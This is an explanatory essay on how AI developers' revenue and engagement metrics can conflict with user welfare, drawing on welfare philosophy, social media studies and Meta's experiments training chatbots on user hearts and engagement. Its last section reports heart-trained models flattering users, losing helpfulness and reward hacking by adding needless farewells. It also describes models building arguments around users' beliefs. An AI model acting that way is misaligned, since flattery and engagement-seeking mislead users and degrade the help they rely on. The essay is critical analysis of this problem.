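# Commercial incentives of AI developers to maximise adoption, and how they can conflict with user welfare

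## How AI developers make money and why user numbers matter

AI developers are companies that build large AI models and sell products that run on them. The best-known product is the chatbot, a program that replies to typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and Meta makes Meta AI. All four have a commercial interest in wide and frequent use, because it brings in payments, helps attract investors and supplies conversations that can help a developer improve its next model.

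A developer's commercial interest in keeping users often works in their favour. People return to a chatbot that helps them, which gives the company good reason to make it accurate, quick and cheap. But people may also return because the chatbot flatters them or because they have come to depend on it, and the company's figures may not distinguish these visits from the others. User welfare means how well a person's life goes as a result of using a product, over time and on reflection. Whether it matches the developer's commercial interest depends a good deal on what the developer charges for and what it measures.

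### Revenue and the cost of a reply

The simplest source of revenue is the subscription, which costs the same whether a user sends ten messages or a thousand. Anthropic charges $20 a month for Claude Pro, according to the investor site inter.capital, and OpenAI sells Go, Plus and Pro plans alongside a free version of ChatGPT.

Businesses can sign contracts that reserve computing capacity at a fixed rate. They can also pay for each use through an API, which lets their own software send text to a model and get text back. Developers price API use by the token, a fragment of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word. Businesses supply more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, and over 1,000 of them each spend more than $1 million a year on Claude. Consumers and businesses each supply about half of OpenAI's revenue.

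The remaining source of revenue is advertising, which OpenAI is expanding fast but shows only to people on its Free and Go plans. Advertisers pay to reach people, so advertising rewards time spent with a chatbot more directly than any other way of earning money from it.

However, the cost of each reply limits developers' incentive to prolong conversations. A model produces text one token at a time, and every token takes a vast number of calculations on expensive chips. Long conversations cost more because the model has to take the earlier exchange into account each time it answers. A social network, by contrast, spends almost nothing on showing someone one more post. A chatbot company that charges a flat fee therefore earns least from its heaviest users, and it loses money on a free user who writes all day until advertising or an upgrade covers the cost. This limit weakens as computing gets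 cheaper and advertising grows.

### Why growth is urgent

The leading independent developers spend more than they earn. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of reporting by Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the same quarter, but its growth slowed and it fell back into an operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The two revenue totals are not quite comparable because Anthropic counts cloud partners' sales of its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share for some of those channels.

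Developers commit to much of their spending in advance. Data centres take years to build, so developers sign contracts for computing power long before they know how many customers will use it. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four quarters at its latest pace would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the amount due in those twelve months. A company in this position has to grow, because it has already agreed to pay for the computing power its expected customers would use.

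Until those customers arrive, investors cover the shortfall. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash during 2026 and has been trying to close a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). That valuation is about 25 times its annual revenue at the November rate. Investors at that price are paying for future revenue, and a large, growing audience is some of the best evidence that it will come. They also react quickly to bad news. AI shares fell when The Wall Street Journal reported on 3 December that OpenAI's revenue had stalled nearly 20% below target.

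On the same day, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, sent staff a memo that changed the company's main yardstick from user numbers to "time-discounted revenue". This means expected future revenue, marked down according to how long the company must wait for it. Brockman wrote that weekly users are among the "proxy metrics", or measurable stand-ins for the real goal, that "require a second step to turn into revenue". According to the fuller account in 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), Brockman also asked staff to plan most projects around six months instead of two years, and argued that the more efficiently OpenAI uses its computing power, the more of it can go towards earning money.

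Use still matters to OpenAI despite the memo. The company intends to keep adding weekly users, a person familiar with its plans told Bloomberg, and both subscriptions and advertising depend on them. But the memo makes clear that user counts were only ever a proxy for money, and they may be a worse proxy for user welfare.

### Adoption, engagement, retention and active users

Adoption is the share of a population that uses a product at all. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) puts ChatGPT's adoption at around 10% of the world's adults by July 2025.

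Active users are the accounts that use a product at least once in a given period, usually a day, week or month. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), one message in seven days is enough to count as active, so a person who asked for one recipe counts the same as a person who wrote for six hours every evening.

Engagement is how often, how long and how intensively existing users use a product. OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI excluded accounts that sent no messages in their first 28 days, so the finding doesn't cover everyone who signed up.

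Retention is the share of users who still use a product after a set time. If 100 people sign up for a chatbot in January and 60 of them still use it in April, three-month retention is 60%.

Adoption and engagement can move in opposite directions. Suppose a chatbot has a million users who each send ten messages a day, and a phone maker then installs it on every handset it sells. A million casual users join, each sending two messages a day. Adoption has doubled, but average engagement has fallen to six messages a day. If the developer then ends its free plan, most of the casual users leave, so adoption falls and average engagement rises.

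Retention and active users can also move in opposite directions. A new image tool might attract ten million new users in a month and keep one in ten of them, which adds a million weekly users even though retention among new users is very low. If a company cuts its marketing budget, fewer people may sign up, but a larger share of them stay because they were already looking for such a product. Retention then rises while the total number of users falls.

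A growing user total can hide a surge in departures, as it did for ChatGPT in 2026. On 28 February, the day after OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, the number of people removing the app rose by about 295% from the previous day, according to Sensor Tower estimates reported in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*. By June the app nonetheless had a billion monthly users, 62% more than a year earlier.

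OpenAI counted 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in September 2025, when it published *How people are using ChatGPT*. By February 2026 there were 900 million, including 50 million individual subscribers. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025, but *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was only getting close in July 2026. By December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million were paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Roughly one user in twelve now pays, which leaves over a billion who use it for free.

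Comparable totals are harder to find for ChatGPT's rivals. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Gemini and 5.4% Claude, MediaPost reported. Sensor Tower estimated that in the year to June monthly users grew by 640% for Claude and by 973% for Meta AI, both from much smaller bases than ChatGPT's. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising on their older services, so a chatbot's own revenue matters less to them than to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic reports more revenue than OpenAI, despite having a fraction of ChatGPT's consumer audience. Different accounting explains some of the gap, but the main reason is that a business running Claude all day pays far more than a person asking ChatGPT everyday questions.

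All the headline totals count accounts or devices, and one person may have several. *How People Use ChatGPT* acknowledges this in a footnote, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. The paper counted signed-in users by their login, and visitors without an account by a cookie, a small identifying file in their browser. Someone with a home account and a work account counts twice, and a visitor who clears their cookies and comes back counts again. Nobody outside OpenAI has a reliable estimate of how many people the 1.2 billion figure represents. Growth in the totals is probably more reliable than the totals themselves, but it is unclear when OpenAI began to include visitors without accounts in its public figures, and that change would look like growth.

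### What a lasting subscriber is worth

Retention gets so much attention because small changes in it are worth a lot of money. Suppose 5% of subscribers to a $20 monthly plan cancel each month. A new subscriber pays for the first month, has a 95% chance of paying for the second, a 95% × 95% chance of paying for the third, and so on. Those chances add up to an average of 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 months, or $400 in revenue. If the developer brings cancellations down to 4%, the average becomes 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 months, and revenue per subscriber rises by a quarter, to $500.

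This calculation assumes that the cancellation rate never changes, but new subscribers tend to leave faster than old ones. It also treats a dollar in two years as equal to a dollar today. A measure like Brockman's would require discounting later revenue at some rate. If the company marks revenue down by 1% for each month it has to wait, the two figures become about $337 and $404. The gain is then 20% instead of 25%, which is still a large reward for persuading one subscriber in a hundred not to cancel each month. Across 100 million subscribers, if all of them paid $20, the undiscounted gain would be $10 billion, as much as OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

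A developer that charges a flat fee has a strong reason to want people to renew, but no direct reason to want long conversations, which only cost it money. However, subscribers who stop opening the app are likely to cancel. Frequent use is therefore an early sign of renewal, and product teams can track it weekly instead of waiting months for cancellations. The developer earns the same fee whether people stay because the product got better or because it made leaving harder.

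### How developers train, test and update a chatbot

Engineers first train a model, a very large set of adjustable numbers, on an enormous body of text. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the next token, and the training software adjusts the numbers slightly so that the token that actually follows becomes more probable. After trillions of such steps, the model can continue almost any passage fluently. It is still a poor assistant, since it may follow a question with five more questions, so engineers train it further on examples of good answers.

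Then people compare two of the chatbot's answers to the same request and pick the better one, many thousands of times. Engineers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people will rate a response. In the usual formula, if answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). If A scores one point higher, that chance is 73%. Next the chatbot writes large numbers of answers, the reward model scores them, and the software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers now combine it with training on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, but the quality of a reply to a worried parent is still a matter of judgment.

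Before updating a chatbot, developers commonly run an A/B test, in which they give random groups of users different versions and compare what the groups do. Because users are assigned at random, a difference in behaviour too large to be chance must come from the versions themselves. With a large audience, these tests can detect very small differences. Suppose 40% of users return the next day. With half a million people in each group, chance will typically shift the difference between the groups by about 0.1 percentage points, so a developer can detect a true improvement of 0.3 points fairly reliably. No individual would notice such a change, but among a billion users it means three million more people returning the next day.

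*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, traces OpenAI's focus on usage to early 2023, when the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that the decision was controversial because researchers could not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. For that month's update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, then the default model, and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. They A/B tested these to see which answers users preferred and how many users returned each day. A separate team also tried the leading version by hand to judge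 its tone.

That October, Turley circulated a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI does not see such goals as conflicting with its users' interests. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to whether people return because it shows that they found ChatGPT useful enough to use again.

### The argument in five premises

Wong's reply is reasonable but incomplete. The case against it rests on five premises, because the fact that companies want to make money is not enough to refute it. If all five hold, developers will tend to build products that serve people less well than they could, even when their own staff wish otherwise, and every company will find it hard to stop.

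1. **Developers gain from adoption.** More users mean more revenue, sooner or later, and an easier time with investors. Anthropic's position suggests that the link is much looser for a company that sells mainly to businesses.

2. **Developers steer products by measures of use.** They set targets for active users and compare candidate versions by how many people come back. The premise would fail if they merely recorded these numbers and decided what to release on other grounds.

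3. **Those measures diverge from user welfare.** A person can use a product more and be worse off for it. The argument leans hardest on this premise, and it is the one Wong's reply disputes. If people returned only to things that did them good, the first two premises would describe a company with excellent incentives.

4. **Optimisation widens the gap.** A measure may track welfare tolerably well while nobody is trying to raise it, and much less well once engineers select, update after update, for whatever moves it. Without this premise the gap might stay small enough to live with.

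5. **Competition punishes a developer that holds back alone.** A company that gives up some use for its users' sake loses customers and funding to rivals that do not. The premise weakens if customers notice restraint and reward it. They sometimes do: after the Pentagon announcement Claude became the most popular free app on the iPhone, TechSpot reported, although what moved people then was surveillance and weapons, not how the chatbot treated them.

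## User welfare and why usage does not measure it

When Hannah Wong defended OpenAI's interest in whether people come back, she treated a return visit as a sign that ChatGPT had helped. How reliable that sign is depends partly on what makes someone's life go well. Philosophers have three main answers to that question.

### Three accounts of welfare

Imagine a man who moves to a new city and spends two hours every evening talking to a chatbot. He enjoys the conversations and looks forward to them. Over the next year he turns down invitations and stops calling his old friends, and by the end he is lonelier than when he arrived.

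According to philosophical hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. On this view, the chatbot has made the man worse off if the loneliness of his weekends outweighs the pleasure of his evenings. But the rating he gives at the end of a conversation will reflect only the pleasure.

Desire theories hold that a life goes well when people get what they want. On the simplest version, a man who wants to talk to a chatbot instead of seeing his friends is better off if he does. Most defenders of the theory care about what he would want if he knew the consequences and thought about them calmly. If he would then have chosen his friends, he is worse off by his own standards, even though he opened the app willingly.

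According to objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, usually including friendship, knowledge and achievement. On this account, the man has lost something even if he is cheerful and regrets nothing. Neither a record of his visits nor a survey of his satisfaction could reveal the loss.

The accounts of welfare usually lead to the same conclusion, because losing friends is unpleasant as well as unwanted. They differ when a user has thought the trade over and is happy with it.

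### The case for trusting what people choose

Economists mostly avoid this dispute by watching behaviour. On the principle of revealed preference, a person who chooses one option when another was available prefers the one they chose. People use ChatGPT voluntarily, can easily switch to a rival, and could spend the time on something else. They also know far more about their own lives than a developer or a researcher does, so they would stop if the conversations were not worth the time.

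By the same reasoning, a product's value in money is the smallest payment that would persuade someone to give it up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimate this value for chatbots in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, but warn that their figures leave out "digital addiction" and any loss of expertise.

This argument is strong for most of what people buy and a reasonable starting point for chatbots. But it makes four assumptions, any of which can be false: that people act on their considered preferences, know what the product does to them, can avoid its effects by not using it, and did not get their preferences from the product.

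### Impulse against considered preference

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a mathematical model of people scrolling through posts or videos with the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips without quite meaning to. The host sees the empty bowl, concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it.

The model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the user impulsively continues to the next one with probability *p*. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets value *v* from each item while its interest lasts, and its interest continues after each item with probability *q*. Each item also takes up time the user could have spent on something else, worth *W*. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real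 ones.

A visit then has two phases. The user is interested for an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) items and gains *v* − *W* from each. Once the interest has gone, impulse holds the user for another *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) items on average, and each of these costs *W* and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives:

- Length of visit = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)
- Net benefit = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*)

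Suppose each item takes a minute, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1. Four versions of the product might compare as follows.

| Version | *q* | *p* | Minutes per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9/10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More interesting | 13/14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Harder to put down | 9/10 | 4/5 | 14 | 6 |
| As hard to put down as the user will tolerate | 9/10 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |

An A/B test that counts minutes cannot distinguish a more interesting version of the product from one that is harder to put down, because both lengthen visits by 40%, even though the first leaves the user better off than the original and the second leaves them worse off. If the company can only make the product harder to put down, and keeps doing so for as long as minutes rise, visits reach 20 minutes and the user gets no benefit. If it goes one step further, the user quits, and minutes drop from 20 to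 zero with no warning in the data. The company in this model only wants to please its users, but good intentions would not correct its mistake of treating minutes as benefit.

More engagement can leave users better off, even when some of it is impulsive. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes harder to put down, as a chatbot's humour might. If *v* rises to 2 + 0.4*p* in the example above, then at *p* = 0.5 the user spends 11 minutes and gains 11, both more than in the original example. At *p* = 0.8 they spend 14 minutes but gain only 9.2. Time spent rises with the user's gain at first, then keeps rising as the gain falls.

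To find out how much real use comes from impulse, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults for *Digital Addiction* (2021) and installed an app on their phones that recorded time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random group could set themselves daily limits, which took effect the next day and which they usually could not override on the spot. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept them into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants also gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which is hard to explain if they preferred the extra 22 minutes.

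The researchers also paid randomly chosen participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, so part of each day's use is habit built by earlier use. Using the two results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on these apps, or 48 minutes a day.

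Excess use varied widely among participants. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary for policymakers, puts it at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and over 100 minutes for 13%. The paper values the loss at roughly $20 billion a year across the United States, but cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value. People can overuse something and still gain from it overall. Paying participants to cut back improved a measure of well-being slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they concentrated better. Happiness, depression and anxiety did not clearly change. The participants were volunteers, studied early in the pandemic, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits, which probably increased the effect.

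### Harm that users cannot see

People can't use self-control to avoid a harm they don't know about. A student who lets a chatbot do the homework gets better marks at once but never sees how much they would have learned without it. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Those who had unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 17% lower in mathematics once researchers took it away. A tutoring version that helped students work through problems without giving them the answers did little or no harm. American parents surveyed for the paper expected, on average, that unrestricted use would raise scores.

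Experts may lose skills as well. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first while their expertise slowly declined. A specialist needs that expertise to notice when the AI is wrong.

Personal advice is hard to judge for a similar reason. Someone who leaves a job at a chatbot's suggestion cannot know how their life would have gone if they had stayed. *Tailored to you* (2026) recounts work by Luettgau and colleagues, who found that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, but that following it did not improve their well-being.

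### Use that makes sense only because others use the product

Revealed preference can fail even when people are perfectly informed and have no trouble stopping. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students what TikTok and Instagram were worth to them. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would later draw a price at random and offer it only to those whose answers implied they would accept it.

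In a study of university students, users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, and $47 to leave Instagram. Such amounts are the usual measure of how much a product benefits its users. The averages fell to $39 and $37 when the researchers told students that they would also ask all the other participants at their university to leave. To have every participant leave together, themselves included, users would pay an average of $24 for TikTok and $6 for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the product's existence.

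The answers are consistent because they involve different comparisons. The $55 comes from comparing having TikTok with being the one person left out, and the $24 from comparing a campus where people use TikTok with one where they don't. The $79 between them is roughly the cost of being left out. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished did not exist. They add that a company in such a market can raise demand by making life worse for non-users.

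Students may have doubted that the mass departure would happen, since the researchers promised to go ahead only if they could recruit two-thirds of a university. This doubt does not seem to have made them undervalue the departure, because those who thought it more likely valued the product's existence even less. General dislike of technology companies does not explain the result either, because students put a clearly positive value on navigation apps under the same procedure. The size of the effect may be specific to college students, who live close together and use these platforms heavily.

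### Preferences that the product changes

A product can also alter what people want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

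In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster among those using the warm versions. Those people also finished the study about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. The warm versions had no measurable benefit for emotional or social health.

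Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, and usage figures measure only the wanting. In a month-long study by Kirk and colleagues, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more fell into this group. Another 45% came to both like and want the AI more, and the warm versions did no measurable harm to health over the month.

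It is also hard to decide which preferences to count once a product has changed them. A change in preferences can be good, as when someone learns to love opera. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a record of choices alone cannot distinguish growth that a person would endorse from drift under pressure or manipulation. Economists have tried to fix this by excluding choices that people make while misinformed or addicted. The paper replies that somebody still has to decide what counts as being informed, which requires some view of what is good for people. That seems right, and it means that excluding these choices gives up much of the neutrality that made revealed preference attractive.

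### How far the evidence carries over to chatbots

Much of this evidence comes from social media, but people use chatbots for a great deal of useful work. Unlike a social media feed, a request for a spreadsheet formula has a natural end. A chatbot that gets the formula right in one reply receives fewer messages than one that needs six attempts, so for this kind of task engagement can understate the benefit. Navigation apps are the better comparison here, and only 5% of the students whom Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues surveyed wanted a world without navigation apps. Kirk and colleagues also found that warmth made a model more engaging without making it more helpful.

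The evidence on impulse therefore applies best to open-ended conversation, entertainment and companionship. The 31% estimate is for phone apps in 2020, before short videos became dominant, and there is no good reason to expect the same share for chatbots. But the reasoning in the Kleinberg model still applies wherever a chatbot can hold someone's attention after they have lost interest.

Useful chatbots also do hidden harm, because people lose skills when a chatbot does a task well enough for them to stop practising. Chatbots can also create social pressure to use them, even without connecting users to their friends. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked parents how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their teenager. The amount rose by more than 60% as the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. Telling parents about the fall in mathematics scores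 raised the share who wanted no students to use AI from 44% to 57%, but barely changed the amount they would pay, so a developer counting subscriptions would miss their objections.

### Measuring long-term benefit

Retention covers a longer period than minutes or ratings, but Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, point out that many companies running recommendation systems moved from clicks to long-term retention and still failed to deal with compulsive use. The researchers want developers to follow people over months, tracking their thinking, relationships, emotional state and sense of control over their lives, and to use the results in training.

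*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) proposes measuring behaviour, preferences and values separately. Developers would ask people what they want when they have time to think, and compare the answers with direct measures of well-being. Edelman and colleagues propose going beyond rankings to structured descriptions of what a person cares about and why. Such a description might show that a health assistant's user wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues concede that these methods are still mostly theoretical.

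Denton and colleagues acknowledge that long studies are hard to run at scale and that people's lives change for many reasons besides a chatbot. A developer could solve much of the second problem by running an A/B test and surveying both groups after three months. Allcott and colleagues found an effect of 0.09 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, at the usual 5% threshold for false alarms, the developer would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.09² ≈ 1,900 people in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's audience.

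The bigger problems are that surveys take longer than an ordinary A/B test, which takes days, and that the people who never answer may be those the product served worst. Surveys will also miss harms that users cannot see. To detect those, a developer would have to test what people can do without the chatbot, as in the mathematics experiment.

### The charge of paternalism

A developer that acted on these measures would sometimes give people less of what they choose. Many users prefer flattering answers, for example, and a company that removes the flattery has decided for them that they are better off without it. Critics can fairly call this paternalistic. People differ in what they want, and about 42% of participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues did not want to change how much they used their phones. Ideas of a good life also vary between cultures, as Denton and colleagues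 acknowledge. An AI company has no special insight into what is good for people, has its own commercial interests, and would repeat any mistake across a very large number of people.

Every chatbot design affects users' choices, because the company has to decide how warm the chatbot is and whether it ends each answer with another question. A company that makes these decisions by counting minutes of use puts users' impulses ahead of their considered preferences, which is no more respectful of what they want than the opposite priority would be.

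Some remedies also avoid most of the objection because they help people do what they have already decided to do. Allcott and colleagues favour tools such as self-imposed time limits for this reason. A chatbot could ask users at a calm moment how they want it to behave late at night, and then keep to their answer. Such tools help students in a collective trap less, because anyone who leaves alone still misses out. But a school or group of friends can agree to cut back together.

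The objection is strongest for an adult who knows the downsides, has thought about them and still wants to spend two hours with a chatbot every evening. On a desire theory of welfare, the product serves him well. His use is clearly bad for him only on an objective-list theory, and a company that sells chatbots is badly placed to impose such a list on him. The company can tell him what it has learned about people who use the product as he does, and leave the decision to him.

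## How usage targets shape a model during training

A usage target changes a chatbot's behaviour only once engineers turn it into a score that training can raise. They can't easily use next week's return visits as that score, because training has to rate millions of individual replies and a return visit depends on much more than any single reply. Developers therefore look for something users do straight away that predicts whether they will come back. Meta has published two unusually detailed accounts of this work.

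### Choosing a signal and learning to predict it

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment on Meta AI, whose users can press and hold a reply to leave a heart or a thumb. They object that ordinary RLHF trains a model to please paid annotators who follow a company's guidelines, when the public may want something different. User reactions are also free and arrive in huge numbers.

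The researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and connected to long-term satisfaction, and they treated retention as evidence of satisfaction. They compared people's reactions on their first day with whether those people were still active 8 to 14 days later. When the share of replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The team chose hearts because they predicted retention best.

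The link is modest. If half of new users normally stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 52%. It is also only a correlation. People who already like a chatbot probably leave more hearts and come back more often, so getting someone to leave an extra heart may not make them return.

Users leave a heart on about one reply in a thousand. The team collected a million replies, chosen so that 10% had hearts, and used them to train a reward model called P[Love] to estimate the chance that a user would leave a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, P[Love] scores the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. It is poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it tends to give refusals lower scores even when refusing is correct.

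Han and colleagues then checked P[Love] against ten earlier versions of Meta's model that nobody had trained to get hearts. Its average score for each version, on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. Meta could therefore predict how many hearts a new version would get before releasing it. The researchers recommend using the score to block releases that would do worse, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. A reward model used this way can influence which chatbot people get even if it plays no part in training.

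### How the weights decide between two replies

For the main experiment, the team trained three versions of Meta's Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to hearts. This weight was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. During training, the model wrote four replies to each prompt and the software adjusted the model towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

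Suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious mistake. One reply corrects the mistake and another praises the plan. Each reply's total score is 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + *w* × affection, where *w* is the weight on affection.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Affection | Total at *w* = 0.1 | Total at *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the mistake | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.850 | 0.890 |
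| Praises the plan | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.815 | 0.955 |

When affection has no weight (*w* = 0), the correction scores 0.085 higher than the praise. Each increase of 1 in *w* raises the praise's score by 0.5 relative to the correction's, so the praise scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.17. This happens even if the weights on helpfulness and safety stay the same. An engineer who raises *w* from 0.1 to 0.3 may think of it as adding some warmth, but the software now rewards the worse answer in every conversation like this one.

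The weighted sum simplifies Meta's method. Han and colleagues trained the three objectives as separate tasks, each with its own prompts and reward model, so they never added up three scores for one reply. The objectives still competed because all three tasks adjusted the same model.

### More hearts and less help

Meta then ran an A/B test, sending at least a million user prompts to each version. Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and by 28% in the aggressive one. Since hearts are so rare, these increases amount to about 97 and 280 extra hearts per million replies. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

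The average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.46 in the moderate version and 1.28 in the aggressive one, which Han and colleagues report as losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Under the usual formula for reward models, a gap of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. The share of unsafe replies to prompts meant to provoke them rose from 11.4% to 12.8% in the moderate version and 12.7% in the aggressive one. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the method wins up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the 28% gain came from the aggressive version, which lost the most helpfulness.

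Both heart-trained versions became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of the baseline's replies, 2.0% of the moderate version's and 2.8% of the aggressive version's, in phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version replied with a string of farewells. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. P[Love] learned this correlation, and training to raise its score made the models say goodbye more often. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

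Signing off too early is bad for both Meta and its users. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Retention was a main reason for choosing hearts, but Han and colleagues report no retention figures for the test, so there is no evidence that the extra hearts brought anyone back.

The farewells were easy to notice, but a flattering reply that sounds sensible could raise the same score without looking like a fault. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of such failures, suggests that simple penalties can remove superficial agreement. It also describes a deeper kind, in which the model builds arguments around what the user already believes and leaves out evidence against it.

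Han and colleagues propose counting hearts only when a reply is helpful enough. In the example above, a minimum helpfulness score of 0.75 would rule out the praise however large *w* became. The rule protects users only as well as the helpfulness score does, but it stops hearts from making up for a bad answer.

### Training for engagement itself

Hearts were a substitute for satisfaction. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, set out to increase engagement directly. Their product lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions of the underlying model over about a year and tested the last eight on the public, using two measures:

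- **Engagement breadth** is the average share of days on which a user engages with the product. Someone who chats on three days out of seven counts as 3/7, and someone who never chats counts as zero.
- **Engagement depth** is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who chat at all.

Each test lasted seven days and typically gave the new version to 10% of traffic and the old one to another 10%. The largest gain in breadth was 8.8%, from version 14, and the largest gain in depth was 19.4%, from version 13. If people had been chatting on two days a week and sending 50 messages, gains of that size would take them to nearly 2.2 days and 60 messages.

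Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight public versions as improvements, although breadth fell by 0.4% in version 8, which could be chance. If every change had lasted and built on the one before, the eight versions together would have raised depth by about 74% and breadth by about 21%. A week is too short to show whether the changes lasted, since novelty alone may increase use of a new version.

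Engagement guided almost every stage of the work. For the main reward model, annotators picked the more engaging of two replies. A/B tests then helped the team decide how to train the model and which version to release. The team switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm after it raised breadth by 1.5% in a test. Letting characters send pictures that users had not asked for helped raise breadth by another 2.1%.

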